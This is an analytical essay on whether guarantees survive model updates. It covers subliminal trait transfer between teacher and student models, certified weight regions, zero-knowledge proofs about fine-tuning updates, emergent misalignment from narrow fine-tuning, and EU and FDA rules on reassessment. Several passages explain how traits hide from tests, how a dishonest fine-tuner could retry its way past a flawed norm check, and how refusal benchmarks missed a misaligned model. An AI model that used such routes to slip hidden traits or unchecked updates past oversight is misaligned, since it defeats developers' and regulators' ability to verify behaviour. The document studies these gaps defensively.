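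In a large network, many different sets of weights fit the same harmless examples, and the student's starting weights influence which set training finds. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point should help move the student towards the teacher. In the simplest case, the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + u, where u is a small change. On a given input, their outputs differ by about g · u, where the gradient g lists how strongly each weight affects the output. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student in the direction (g · u)g. The part of that movement along u is proportional to (g · u)², which can't be negative. So every small step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it the same distance away, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The calculation doesn't guarantee this for a student that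 starts from different weights.

In most experiments, a shared starting point makes a large difference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters transferred through a teacher's answers to everyday instructions. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved from about 27% to 60% in the best setup, while a student with a different base model went from 9.8% to 9.5%.

Tang and colleagues looked at which part of a shared history matters, using small Pythia models, including some from the PolyPythias collection. They trained many students on a teacher's numbers and counted a run as a success if the student's preference for the animal was stronger than in every control run:

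| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column leaves out unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller. Even so, the largest gain between models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. A separate starting point makes transfer less likely and usually much weaker, but a developer can't guarantee that it prevents it.

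The reason for the gap is still disputed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher's instruction acts like a fixed push on its internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce the push. Such pushes helped predict numbers written by the same model more reliably than numbers written by another, which fits the weaker transfer between models. The paper also found that traits such a push could not induce did not transfer. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern at first, but could no longer detect it after accounting for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

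Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary training produces the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared when they trained small adapters with LoRA, a common method, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, criticised that experiment for not adjusting the learning rate to the size of the adapter. When they trained a student on about 25,800 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, it named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% with full fine-tuning. With far more data, full fine-tuning passed on the preference too. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full fine-tuning, so "artifact" seems too strong. Small adapters do clearly make the effect easier to produce.

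Tests can easily miss an inherited trait. One student model that Nief and colleagues trained mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when the system prompt matched the one used in training. Without a system prompt, the share was 13%, close to the original model's 9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave their own name, "Qwen", as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday questions.

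Whether a student should count as a descendant depends on the property. Differential privacy passes to students regardless of their starting weights, because generating answers and training another model on them is post-processing. A student trained on VaultGemma's answers has the same privacy bound for VaultGemma's pretraining sequences, unless its developer also uses those sequences directly. An architectural limit doesn't pass to a student with a different architecture. Anyone claiming that a lineage never used dataset D should specify whether a teacher could have used it.

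The provenance record for claims about behaviour should name every teacher, because a test that compares weights would treat a student with a separate starting point as unrelated to its teacher. It should also name models that only selected the data. Feng and colleagues studied a method in which the teacher only scores existing pairs of answers, and students trained on the highest-scoring pairs could still acquire the teacher's bias.

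## Guarantees that cover future versions: certified regions of weights and checks on each update

Differential privacy carries over to later versions of a model, but most people who rely on a model want to know how those versions will behave. Fine-tuning can change behaviour, so a guarantee about behaviour needs either a limit on the updates or a new check after each one. Software engineers face a similar choice with compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run.

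### Two ways to trust a compiler

A developer who has proved that some source code is correct still needs to know that the compiler won't introduce a mistake. One solution is to prove the compiler correct once, as Xavier Leroy and his colleagues did for CompCert, a C compiler. They proved that whenever CompCert produces a program, the program does only what the source code allows. The theorem excludes source code whose meaning the C standard leaves undefined, but it covers programs nobody has written yet.

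The other solution is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998. A separate checker compares each compiled program with its source, so the compiler needs no proof. The checker has to run on every compilation, and it may reject a correct translation that it can't verify, but it still works after someone rewrites the compiler. CompCert itself uses this approach for one difficult stage, with a checker that its developers have proved correct.

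Developers can prove in advance that future versions of a neural network will meet a specification by finding a set of weight settings that all meet it and keeping every update inside that set. They can also check each new version by running a verifier or a test on its weights.

The comparison with compilers fails on what has to stay the same. A compiler must preserve the meaning of the source code, which the language's rules define exactly. Someone who fine-tunes a model wants some of its behaviour to change and the rest to stay the same, and has to specify which. That may be possible for an aircraft controller, but nobody has an exact definition of the behaviour a chatbot should keep. Quantization is the closest to compiling, because the smaller model is supposed to compute roughly the same function as the original.

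### A box of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call their region of safe weights a "locally invariant domain". The simplest kind is a box, which gives each weight its own interval. To certify a box, they apply interval arithmetic to ranges of weights, just as verifiers apply it to ranges of inputs.

The toy network f(x) = v · ReLU(w · x) + b has w = 2, v = −1 and b = 3, and its output must stay above 0 for x from 0 to 1. Suppose each weight may move by up to r in either direction, where r is less than 1:

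1. w is at most 2 + r, so ReLU(w · x) lies in [0, 2 + r].
2. v is at least −(1 + r), so v · ReLU(w · x) is at least −(1 + r)(2 + r).
3. b is at least 3 − r, so f(x) is at least 3 − r − (1 + r)(2 + r).
4. That expression simplifies to 1 − 4r − r².

The specification holds whenever 1 − 4r − r² is above 0, so r must be below √5 − 2, or about 0.236. This limit is exact because at r = √5 − 2, the worst corner of the box (w ≈ 2.236, v ≈ −1.236, b ≈ 2.764) gives f(1) = 0. With r = 0.2, the lowest possible output is 0.16.

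Keeping updates inside a certified box takes very little computation. After each training step, an operation called projection moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. Suppose fine-tuning proposes w = 2.9, v = −1.1 and b = 3.1, which violates the specification because f(1) = −0.09. If r is 0.2, projection lowers w to 2.2 and leaves v and b unchanged, so the lowest output becomes 0.68.

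The box also excludes many good networks. For example, an update that rescales the weights to w = 4 and v = −0.5 leaves the network's function unchanged, but projection would then move them to w = 2.2 and v = −0.8, which compute a different function.

Equal intervals suit this network badly because any network with w at most 2.2, v at least −1.2 and b at least 2.8 meets the specification, with no limit in the other direction. A better method would choose each end of each interval separately.

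### Searching for a large region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do choose the ends separately, using an optimiser. Their requirement is usually about average performance on a set of examples, such as keeping at least 90% accuracy. If φ measures how badly a model does on an example and δ is the highest acceptable average, the problem is:

maximise the size of T, subject to: for every θ′ in T, the average of φ(θ′) over the examples ≤ δ

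Solving this exactly is intractable, so the method restricts T to simple shapes such as boxes and replaces the worst case with an interval bound for each example. The optimiser alternates between widening the intervals and adjusting a penalty λ, which grows when the bound exceeds δ. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses a smoothed version. A final calculation of the actual accuracy is then needed to certify the finished box, because the optimiser may stop at one that slightly breaks the limit.

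The bound is safe but pessimistic, partly because it assumes the worst weights separately for each example. Suppose a network has one weight, w, between −1 and 1. It gets example A right when w is above −0.5 and example B right when w is below 0.5. The network gets at least one example right at every value of w, so its accuracy never falls below 50%. But it gets A wrong at w = −1 and B wrong at w = 1, so the bound certifies 0%.

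The bound is even looser for deeper networks. Uncertainty about a weight in an early layer spreads through all the later layers, so the optimiser tends to give early layers very narrow intervals. In a deep network, the early layers can end up effectively frozen.

The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful either. An optimiser can easily enlarge a box by widening the intervals of weights that barely affect the output, but changing those weights does little to help the network learn anything new. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the most useful boxes appeared early in the search, so they save several and choose among them later.

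When a model learns several tasks in turn, the developer can certify a region for each task and keep only the overlap, but the overlap can become too small to allow further learning. A developer who has kept examples from the earlier tasks can instead certify a new region around the current weights. In the toy network, an update inside the r = 0.2 box could reach w = 1.8, v = −0.8 and b = 3.2. Around that point, equal intervals are safe up to a half-width of about 0.436, almost twice the original limit. Successive versions can therefore move far from the original weights, but each new region needs a new proof.

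### What the experiments certified

The first experiments used a small image classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. It learned the ten handwritten digits of MNIST two at a time, while projection kept its weights inside the certified regions. In the hardest version, the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen so far. Its accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Average accuracy fell for every method as tasks were added.

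A separate test on the hardest version shows how much a certified region can restrict learning. With an ordinary region, accuracy on the second pair of digits was only 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four digits. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair gave the other weights more room to change, and accuracy rose to 39%. When the optimiser could use examples of the second pair to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy reached 73%. These averages come from 15 runs that varied widely, but the differences are large. The best result required knowing in advance what the update would be for, and developers often don't know that.

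The experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, started from a ResNet18 model pretrained to recognise images. After the first task, training changed only the final layer, and the certified region covered only that layer. The guaranteed accuracies were lower than the measured accuracies of other methods, as one would expect of a worst-case bound.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also used language models, but only to produce inputs. Models from OpenAI, Voyage and other companies turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a single trainable layer classified it as hateful or not. The researchers certified a region for this layer using one dataset, then fine-tuned it on five others. The certified bounds were high enough to be informative, sometimes with little or no loss on the new data. They describe this as evidence that such guarantees can work in real systems built on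 language models. It is good evidence for classifiers on top of a frozen model, but none of these regions covers the weights inside a language model.

Computation was not the main obstacle at this scale. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with certification and 16 without it.

### Correcting for the sample

A certified average on a finite set of examples may be too optimistic about new data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality. If φ ranges from 0 to 1 and there are N fresh examples, then with probability at least 1 − β the true average exceeds the measured one by no more than

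√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

For 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, that is √(4.605 / 20,000), or about 0.015. A certified accuracy of 90% on the sample therefore supports a claim of 88.5% for new examples from the same distribution.

One correction for sampling error can cover every model in the region, because the interval bound already accounts for the worst weights in the region on each example. If the region was fixed before anyone drew the examples, the bound's values on those examples are independent and can be averaged as usual. The guarantee then holds for any later update that stays in the region, even if someone chooses the update after seeing the sample.

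If the optimiser used the same examples to choose the region, the inequality does not apply. The optimiser widens the region until it only just meets the limit on those examples, so the region looks better on them than it really is. Choosing the best of ten saved regions on a single fresh sample causes a milder version of this problem. Allowing for all ten raises the correction from 1.5 points to about 1.9.

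Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the examples must be held out during training, but their pseudocode passes the same dataset to the training step and to the search for a region. A certificate produced that way is a proof about those examples, and a claim about new data would require a fresh sample.

### Proving that an update had low rank

Anyone who has the updated weights can check whether each one lies in its interval. When the weights are secret, the fine-tuner has to prove that the update was within bounds. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, designed zero-knowledge proofs that an update stayed within a stated limit. The original developer publishes a commitment to the base weights, and the fine-tuner publishes a commitment to the new weights and proves that the difference between the two sets of weights has the required form. This takes much less work than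 proving every training step, but it gives no information about the training data.

Their most convincing protocol limits the rank of the change made to each weight matrix. A rank-1 change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and a rank-8 change is a sum of eight of these. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters produces low-rank changes. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 change can be described with 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

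The proof turns each matrix into a polynomial in which the entry in row i and column j multiplies XⁱYʲ, counting from 0. Consider this change to four weights:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 |

Its polynomial is 1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY, which equals (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y). The polynomial of a rank-1 change is always a function of X times a function of Y, and the polynomial of a rank-8 change is a sum of eight such products. The fine-tuner commits to these functions, then the verifier picks a random point, where both sides of the equation must be equal. In this example, both sides equal 77 at X = 3 and Y = 5.

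If the last entry were 5 instead of 4, the change would have rank 2 and its polynomial would equal 92 at that point, so the check would fail. Someone cheating could commit to different functions, but no product of a function of X and a function of Y would match the change's polynomial everywhere, and two different polynomials of limited degree agree at very few points. For matrices of up to 4,096 × 4,096 weights, with arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime, the chance that a false claim passes the check is below 2⁻²⁴³.

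Shang and colleagues tried the full system on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with rank-8 adapters:

| Part of the model | Limit on the change | Proof size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 attention matrices | Rank 8 | 106 KB | 1.4 minutes |
| 24 feedforward matrices | Norm (overall size) 3.0 | 1.6 MB | 4.6 minutes |
| Token embedding | At most 200 weights | 30 KB | 12 seconds |

All 48 attention matrices passed with a limit of 8 and failed with a limit of 4. The whole proof took about 10 milliseconds to check. But the prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments that the rank protocol relies on, so these times don't measure the speed of a secure version. Oddly, the feedforward matrices changed by a norm of up to 2.9, even though they are described as outside the adapters and ordinary LoRA training would leave them unchanged.

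Rounding can also make a valid update fail an exact rank check. The 2×2 weight change with entries 0.36, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.64 has rank 1, because it is the column (0.6, 0.8) times the row (0.6, 0.8). Rounded to one decimal place, the entries become 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the matrix has rank 2. Similarly, a rank-8 update may fail the check if a developer merges the adapter into the model and rounds the result to 16 bits. Keeping the adapter in a separate file avoids this.

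### A flaw in the norm protocol

The norm of an update is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. To show that it is at most ε, the protocol of Shang and colleagues uses m rounds of random signs. In each round, every weight gets a random +1 or −1. The fine-tuner multiplies each weight's change by its sign, adds up the results and proves that the total lies between −τ and τ, where

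τ = ε · √(2 ln(2m/δ))

With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, τ is about 4.4ε. An honest update rarely produces a total that large, so it almost always passes.

A sound protocol also has to reject updates that are too big, and the proof of this part contains an error. It uses a theorem that puts an upper limit on the chance of a large total as if it put one on the chance of a small total. The paper concludes that the protocol catches any update with a norm above about 1.35ε at least 99.5% of the time. But if one weight moves by 4ε and the rest stay the same, every total is either 4ε or −4ε, which is within the threshold, so the update always passes.

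When a change is spread over many weights, the totals approximately follow a normal distribution, which gives these chances of rejection over 40 rounds:

| Norm of the update | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| ε | 0.04% |
| 1.35ε | 4% |
| 1.5ε | 13% |
| 2ε | 68% |
| 3ε | 99.8% |

Shang and colleagues report that their prototype rejected 498 of 500 updates (99.6%) with a norm of 1.5ε, but the threshold they state could not have produced that result. A threshold low enough to reject 99.6% of those updates would also reject about 16% of honest updates with a norm of 0.8ε, the size used in their speed tests. They report no false alarms in 500 honest trials but don't give the size of those updates. The error was still in the paper in July 2026.

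A correct proof of the 0.5% error rate would not be enough either. The fine-tuner gets the random signs by hashing the commitments, so a dishonest fine-tuner whose update fails the check can commit to the same weights again, get new signs and retry. With a 0.5% chance of passing each time, a bad update would pass after about 200 attempts on average.

The protocol does prove something weaker but useful. If the underlying cryptography is sound, an accepted proof shows that no single weight has moved by more than a threshold, which is 4.4ε for 40 rounds. Suppose one weight has moved further than that, and the other weights contribute some amount a to the total. Each round either adds the large change to a or subtracts it, with equal probability, and at least one of these choices puts the total outside the threshold. Each round therefore has at least a 50% chance of catching the change, so the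 probability that the change passes all 40 rounds is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. With 128 rounds, retrying would be hopeless, and the threshold would rise only to about 4.7ε.

### Fitting the proof to the region

A proof about an update guarantees behaviour only if the permitted updates stay inside a certified region. A rank limit can't ensure this, because a low-rank change can be any size. In the toy network, each weight is a 1 × 1 matrix, so every change has rank at most 1, even changing w from 2 to 100.

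A true norm limit keeps the weights inside a box if it is no larger than the box's smallest half-width, because no single weight can change by more than the norm of the whole update. For the toy network, any norm limit below 0.236 is safe. The random-sign protocol can also keep the weights inside the box if ε is smaller. With 40 rounds and ε = 0.05, an accepted proof shows that no weight moved by more than 0.22, so the weights are still inside the box.

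When there are many weights, a norm limit strict enough to keep every update inside the box also rules out most of the box. GPT-2's feedforward matrices have about 2.36 million weights each. A norm limit of 3.0 allows every weight in one of them to move by about 0.002, or a single weight to move by 3. To guarantee that no weight moves by more than 0.002, the limit would have to be 0.002, so an update that changed all the weights equally could move each by only about 0.0000013.

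Setting separate limits for each matrix keeps the narrow intervals in the early layers from restricting the whole model, and Shang and colleagues already check each matrix separately. But language models still have no certified region to fit the limits to, because interval bounds become too loose in deep networks. Shang and colleagues also say that their proofs constrain how the weights change but not how the model behaves, and they recommend testing its behaviour as well.

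### When a rank-1 change alters behaviour

Even the tightest possible rank limit permits serious misbehaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice. In one setup, they trained only one rank-1 adapter.

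They then asked the model eight harmless questions, collected 50 answers to each, and had another language model score them. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply after training on the risky advice. The update had rank 1, so a rank-8 policy would have accepted it.

A low-rank change can still be large in other ways. The adapter had a scaling factor of 256, which multiplies its effect on the weights, so a limit on the norm of the change might have caught it. Choosing that limit with confidence would require knowing how large a change the model can tolerate.

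The experiment also shows that the wrong test can miss misalignment. Rao and colleagues tried StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, but its responses to harmful requests hardly changed. A developer who rechecked only the model's refusals would probably have approved the new version.

Rao and colleagues found that the model's apparent recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model, and further training on risky advice didn't bring the problem back, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They used only one base model, and their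 results don't show how common the problem is. The results do show that a superficial feature of the training data, such as answer length, can affect how a model behaves after an update, and a proof about the update's rank doesn't cover that effect.

### Reusing an old proof to check a new version

If no region or limit covers an update, the developer has to check the new version directly. For small networks, a verifier can do this faster by reusing work from the previous proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the record of how branch-and-bound split the problem in that proof.

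For example, the original proof for the two-neuron network g(x) = 1.8 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) took three interval calculations, one on the whole input range and one on each half. If an update changes the 2 to 2.1, a verifier that has stored the split can start with the halves, where the lower bounds are now 0.75 and 0.2. It then needs only two calculations.

If the update had changed the 2 to 2.4, the bound on the upper half would be −0.1, which is inconclusive. The verifier would then split that half again and get bounds of 0.5 and 0.15, which complete the proof. The verifier uses the old record only to choose where to start. It recalculates every bound with the new weights, so an outdated record can slow it down but can't make it accept a false claim.

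IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the original proof. In an example with four neurons, verifying an updated network from scratch took nine bound calculations. Starting from the old splits took five, and removing an unhelpful split first reduced the total to three. Ugare and colleagues prove that if the weights change by less than a certain amount, the old and new networks need exactly the same splits. In their experiments, the splits were often similar even after larger changes, such as quantization.

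The average speedup was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a maximum of 43 times. Similar methods save more time on ordinary programs, because an edit usually affects one small part of a program, while an update to a network often changes weights in every layer.

Other information from an old proof is riskier to reuse. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that stores combinations of neuron states it has ruled out. For g, it could record that the first neuron is never on while the second is off. The paper uses these records to save work on new questions about the same network. But if an update changed the second neuron's weight from 2 to −2, that combination would occur for every positive x, and relying on the old record could produce a false proof. The paper also notes that general changes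 may force a verifier to repeat much of its work, as some other algorithms do in the worst case.

Some methods analyse the difference between two closely related networks, as *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes in its review of earlier research. This is the nearest equivalent of translation validation. The original toy network's output never falls below 1. Changing w from 2 to 2.3 lowers the output by at most 0.3, so the new network's output never falls below 0.7. The method works well when the two networks are meant to behave alike, as with quantization. It is less useful for fine-tuning, which is often meant to change some outputs a lot.

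Making verification two or four times faster isn't enough to make it practical for large language models, so each new version still has to be tested again. Frequent updates also increase the amount of testing each version needs. If a developer releases 50 versions and tests each independently at 95% confidence, two or three of the 50 claims could be wrong. Keeping the chance of any wrong claim below 5% requires 99.9% confidence for each version. To support a claimed failure rate below one in a million, each version must then handle about 6.9 million requests without a failure, compared with about 3 million if there were only one version.

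## What laws and developers' policies count as the same model

Retesting every version in full is expensive, so regulators and developers have rules about which changes call for a new assessment, and these rules depend on what counts as the same model. If every version is a separate model, a developer has to repeat the assessment after even the smallest fix, but if a whole lineage is one model, people may rely on an old test for weights that nobody has tested.

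### Three meanings of "model" in one document

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter. The European Commission's web page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

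The chapter's glossary gives "model" three meanings:

| Where the word appears | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The chapter in general | Whichever version or versions the context makes relevant |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | All the versions that together create the risk |
| Comparing one model with another | A single version |

The second meaning includes the most advanced versions, copies of them with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Suppose a company sells a model that refuses to write malware and keeps a copy without that safeguard for its own tests. A thief would want the copy, so assessing only the public version would understate the risk. The second meaning therefore requires evidence about several artifacts, while the third requires evidence about one. The two checkpoints called Claude Mythos Preview would be parts of one model under the second meaning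 and two models under the third.

Before releasing a model, the company must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must describe each version on the market, compare test scores across versions, and outline how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. It doesn't have to include hashes, so a regulator couldn't tell from the report alone whether the version in service is one it describes.

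### When a new model can borrow an old one's assessment

The single-version meaning matters most for a shortcut in the code. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
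3. The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that it could expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

Lower scores count as safer here because the benchmarks measure abilities that could be dangerous.

A company that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the conditions hold for every systemic risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to the report. It still has to assess the new model before release and explain to the AI Office why the conditions hold.

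*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause". Its example is a company that trains large, medium and small models together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and shows that the largest is safe. The shortcut doesn't require the smaller models to descend from the largest. The reference model can even be another company's, if the company using the shortcut knows enough about it.

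The reasoning is fairly good for risks that depend on ability. If a strong model can't help someone make a pathogen, a model that does worse on every relevant test probably can't either. But the comparison needs precise measurements. Suppose there are five benchmarks of 500 questions each, and the reference model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. If the new model is equally capable and its answers are independent of the reference model's, it would still score higher on at least one benchmark about 96% of the time by chance.

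A margin of 6 points would let that model pass all five comparisons about 88% of the time. But 6 points is hard to call negligible, and about 40% of the time the margin would also pass a model that was truly 3 points better on every benchmark. The code calls for a wide safety margin for measurement error, which would make the test stricter and cause even more equally capable models to fail. Asking more questions would be better because it reduces the error.

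The conditions are much weaker for risks that depend on how a model tends to behave. A less capable model can be more willing to help an attacker. Only the third condition clearly covers this, and it mainly concerns differences the company already knows about, which will be fewer if the company tests less. Rao and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions but responded to harmful requests much as before, so it could easily pass if the company had looked only at refusals.

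The comparisons can also start from a model that never had a full assessment. A reference model normally needs one that found its risks acceptable, but a model released before July 2025 can qualify without one if the company has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Induction needs a first model that has the property, and here the evidence that it does may be only that nobody has reported a serious problem.

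Once a company has done its own assessment of model B and reported it to the AI Office, B can become the reference for C, and C for D. Each model could be slightly more capable than the last and still fall within the margin. The conditions don't require the company to compare D with the original model, so independent evaluators might see only the first model in a long series. The AI Office could object under the condition that there be no other reasonable grounds for concern, but only if someone notices how much the models have changed over the series.

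If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a danger, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

### The same file can be an old model or a new one

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a much broader idea of a model. A model begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that gives it its general abilities, and everything its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as further development of the same model. The Commission explains that providers distil, quantize and merge models in ways that make it difficult to say where one ends and another begins.

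Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is using more than a third of the original training computation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the changes from the draft guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly limits this threshold to outside companies. The original provider's own changes never create a new model, whatever their size.

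If the original provider trains a model further, using 40% as much computation as the original training, the result still counts as the same model. If an unrelated company trained the same weights in exactly the same way, it would become the provider of a new model, even if the two resulting files had the same hash.

Treating all versions as one model makes more sense as a way of assigning responsibility than as a claim about weights. The original provider must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risk throughout the model's life. If each version were a new model, a provider could try to escape those duties by renaming it. Counting the versions as one model doesn't entitle the provider to reuse an old test result.

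The threshold is more worrying as a guide to how a model will behave. The Commission justifies it partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. For a model that anyone can download, this comes close to requiring a lineage claim that covers all training by outsiders up to a third of the original computation.

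No available evidence supports a claim that wide. A third of the pretraining computation would be about 600 times what O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack, and much smaller amounts have removed other safeguards. The threshold also does not depend on what the computation was for, so harmless training on French poetry could exceed it even though a short run that removes a model's refusals would fall far below it.

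A modifier who doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold, which for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a modifier who knew that could use up to 10²⁵, three times the fixed threshold. Read literally, the rule also applies to each company's modification separately. Five companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, for a total of 150%, without any of them exceeding the threshold. The toy network had the same problem when a limit applied to each update instead of the total change.

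The Commission's documents differ slightly in how firm they make the threshold sound. The guidelines call it indicative, and the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), interprets them as requiring case-by-case judgement. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. A company that had made a drastic change using little computation might read the FAQ and wrongly conclude that it had nothing to check. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation, and it has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

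A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, which is the cautious assumption when nobody has tested it. The company must then take on the full duties of assessing and reducing that risk.

The EU also has to distinguish minor from significant changes to AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), rules for these systems will apply from December 2027, but systems already in service will have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Operators of existing systems therefore have a reason to describe each change as minor.

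### Approving future changes in advance

One way to avoid arguing over each change is to agree beforehand on which changes are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts:

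1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the score that each new version must reach.
3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

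A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it on images from two more makes of scanner, without changing its purpose or the patients it is for. The protocol reserves 400 scans that show a bleed for testing, and the manufacturer may not train on them. A new version can be released only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 90% of bleeds, which requires finding at least 371 of the 400. If it finds fewer, the old version remains in use.

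The plan resembles a certified region because both set a boundary in advance and allow any update inside it. But a certified region comes with a proof that every permitted set of weights meets the specification, so an update needs no further test. The FDA has no such proof about future weights and has instead approved a procedure for checking them. That makes the plan closer to translation validation, where a trusted checker examines every output of an untrusted compiler.

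The result is still a kind of lineage claim, because every released version has passed the same test, whatever the retraining did to its weights. But a version whose true detection rate is only 90% has about a 4% chance of finding 371 or more bleeds, so a manufacturer that keeps retraining until a version passes will eventually get one through by luck. A careful protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans.

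American law also guards against the drift that the EU's shortcut allows. Manufacturers bring many new devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new one with the version that the FDA originally authorised, so a series of small changes can't gradually lower the standard for the next product. The EU code could adopt the same rule by requiring developers to compare every "similarly safe" model with a reference model that independent evaluators had tested.

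The FDA's approach would be much harder to apply to a chatbot. A program that looks for bleeding does one task, and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan, but a general-purpose model has millions of uses, too many for its developer to set a passing score for each. A developer could still use such a plan for one measurable property, such as the share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that the model fulfils, and state that the plan covers nothing else.

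### What makes a developer test again

The leading developers at first based their triggers for new tests on computation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reviewed three early policies and found that they typically scheduled tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises OpenAI's first framework, which called for new tests at least every time effective training computation doubled. Effective computation also counts improvements in algorithms. The testers would first fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without its safeguards.

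Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the trigger at a fourfold increase in computation, and Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, the three rules would require about six, three and two rounds of testing. Nobody has shown that a model can't become dangerous between two rounds. Fine-tuning uses so little computation that it might never reach any of these triggers, so Anthropic also set a limit of six months of fine-tuning progress between tests, and Google DeepMind set one of three months. All three companies have since revised their policies.

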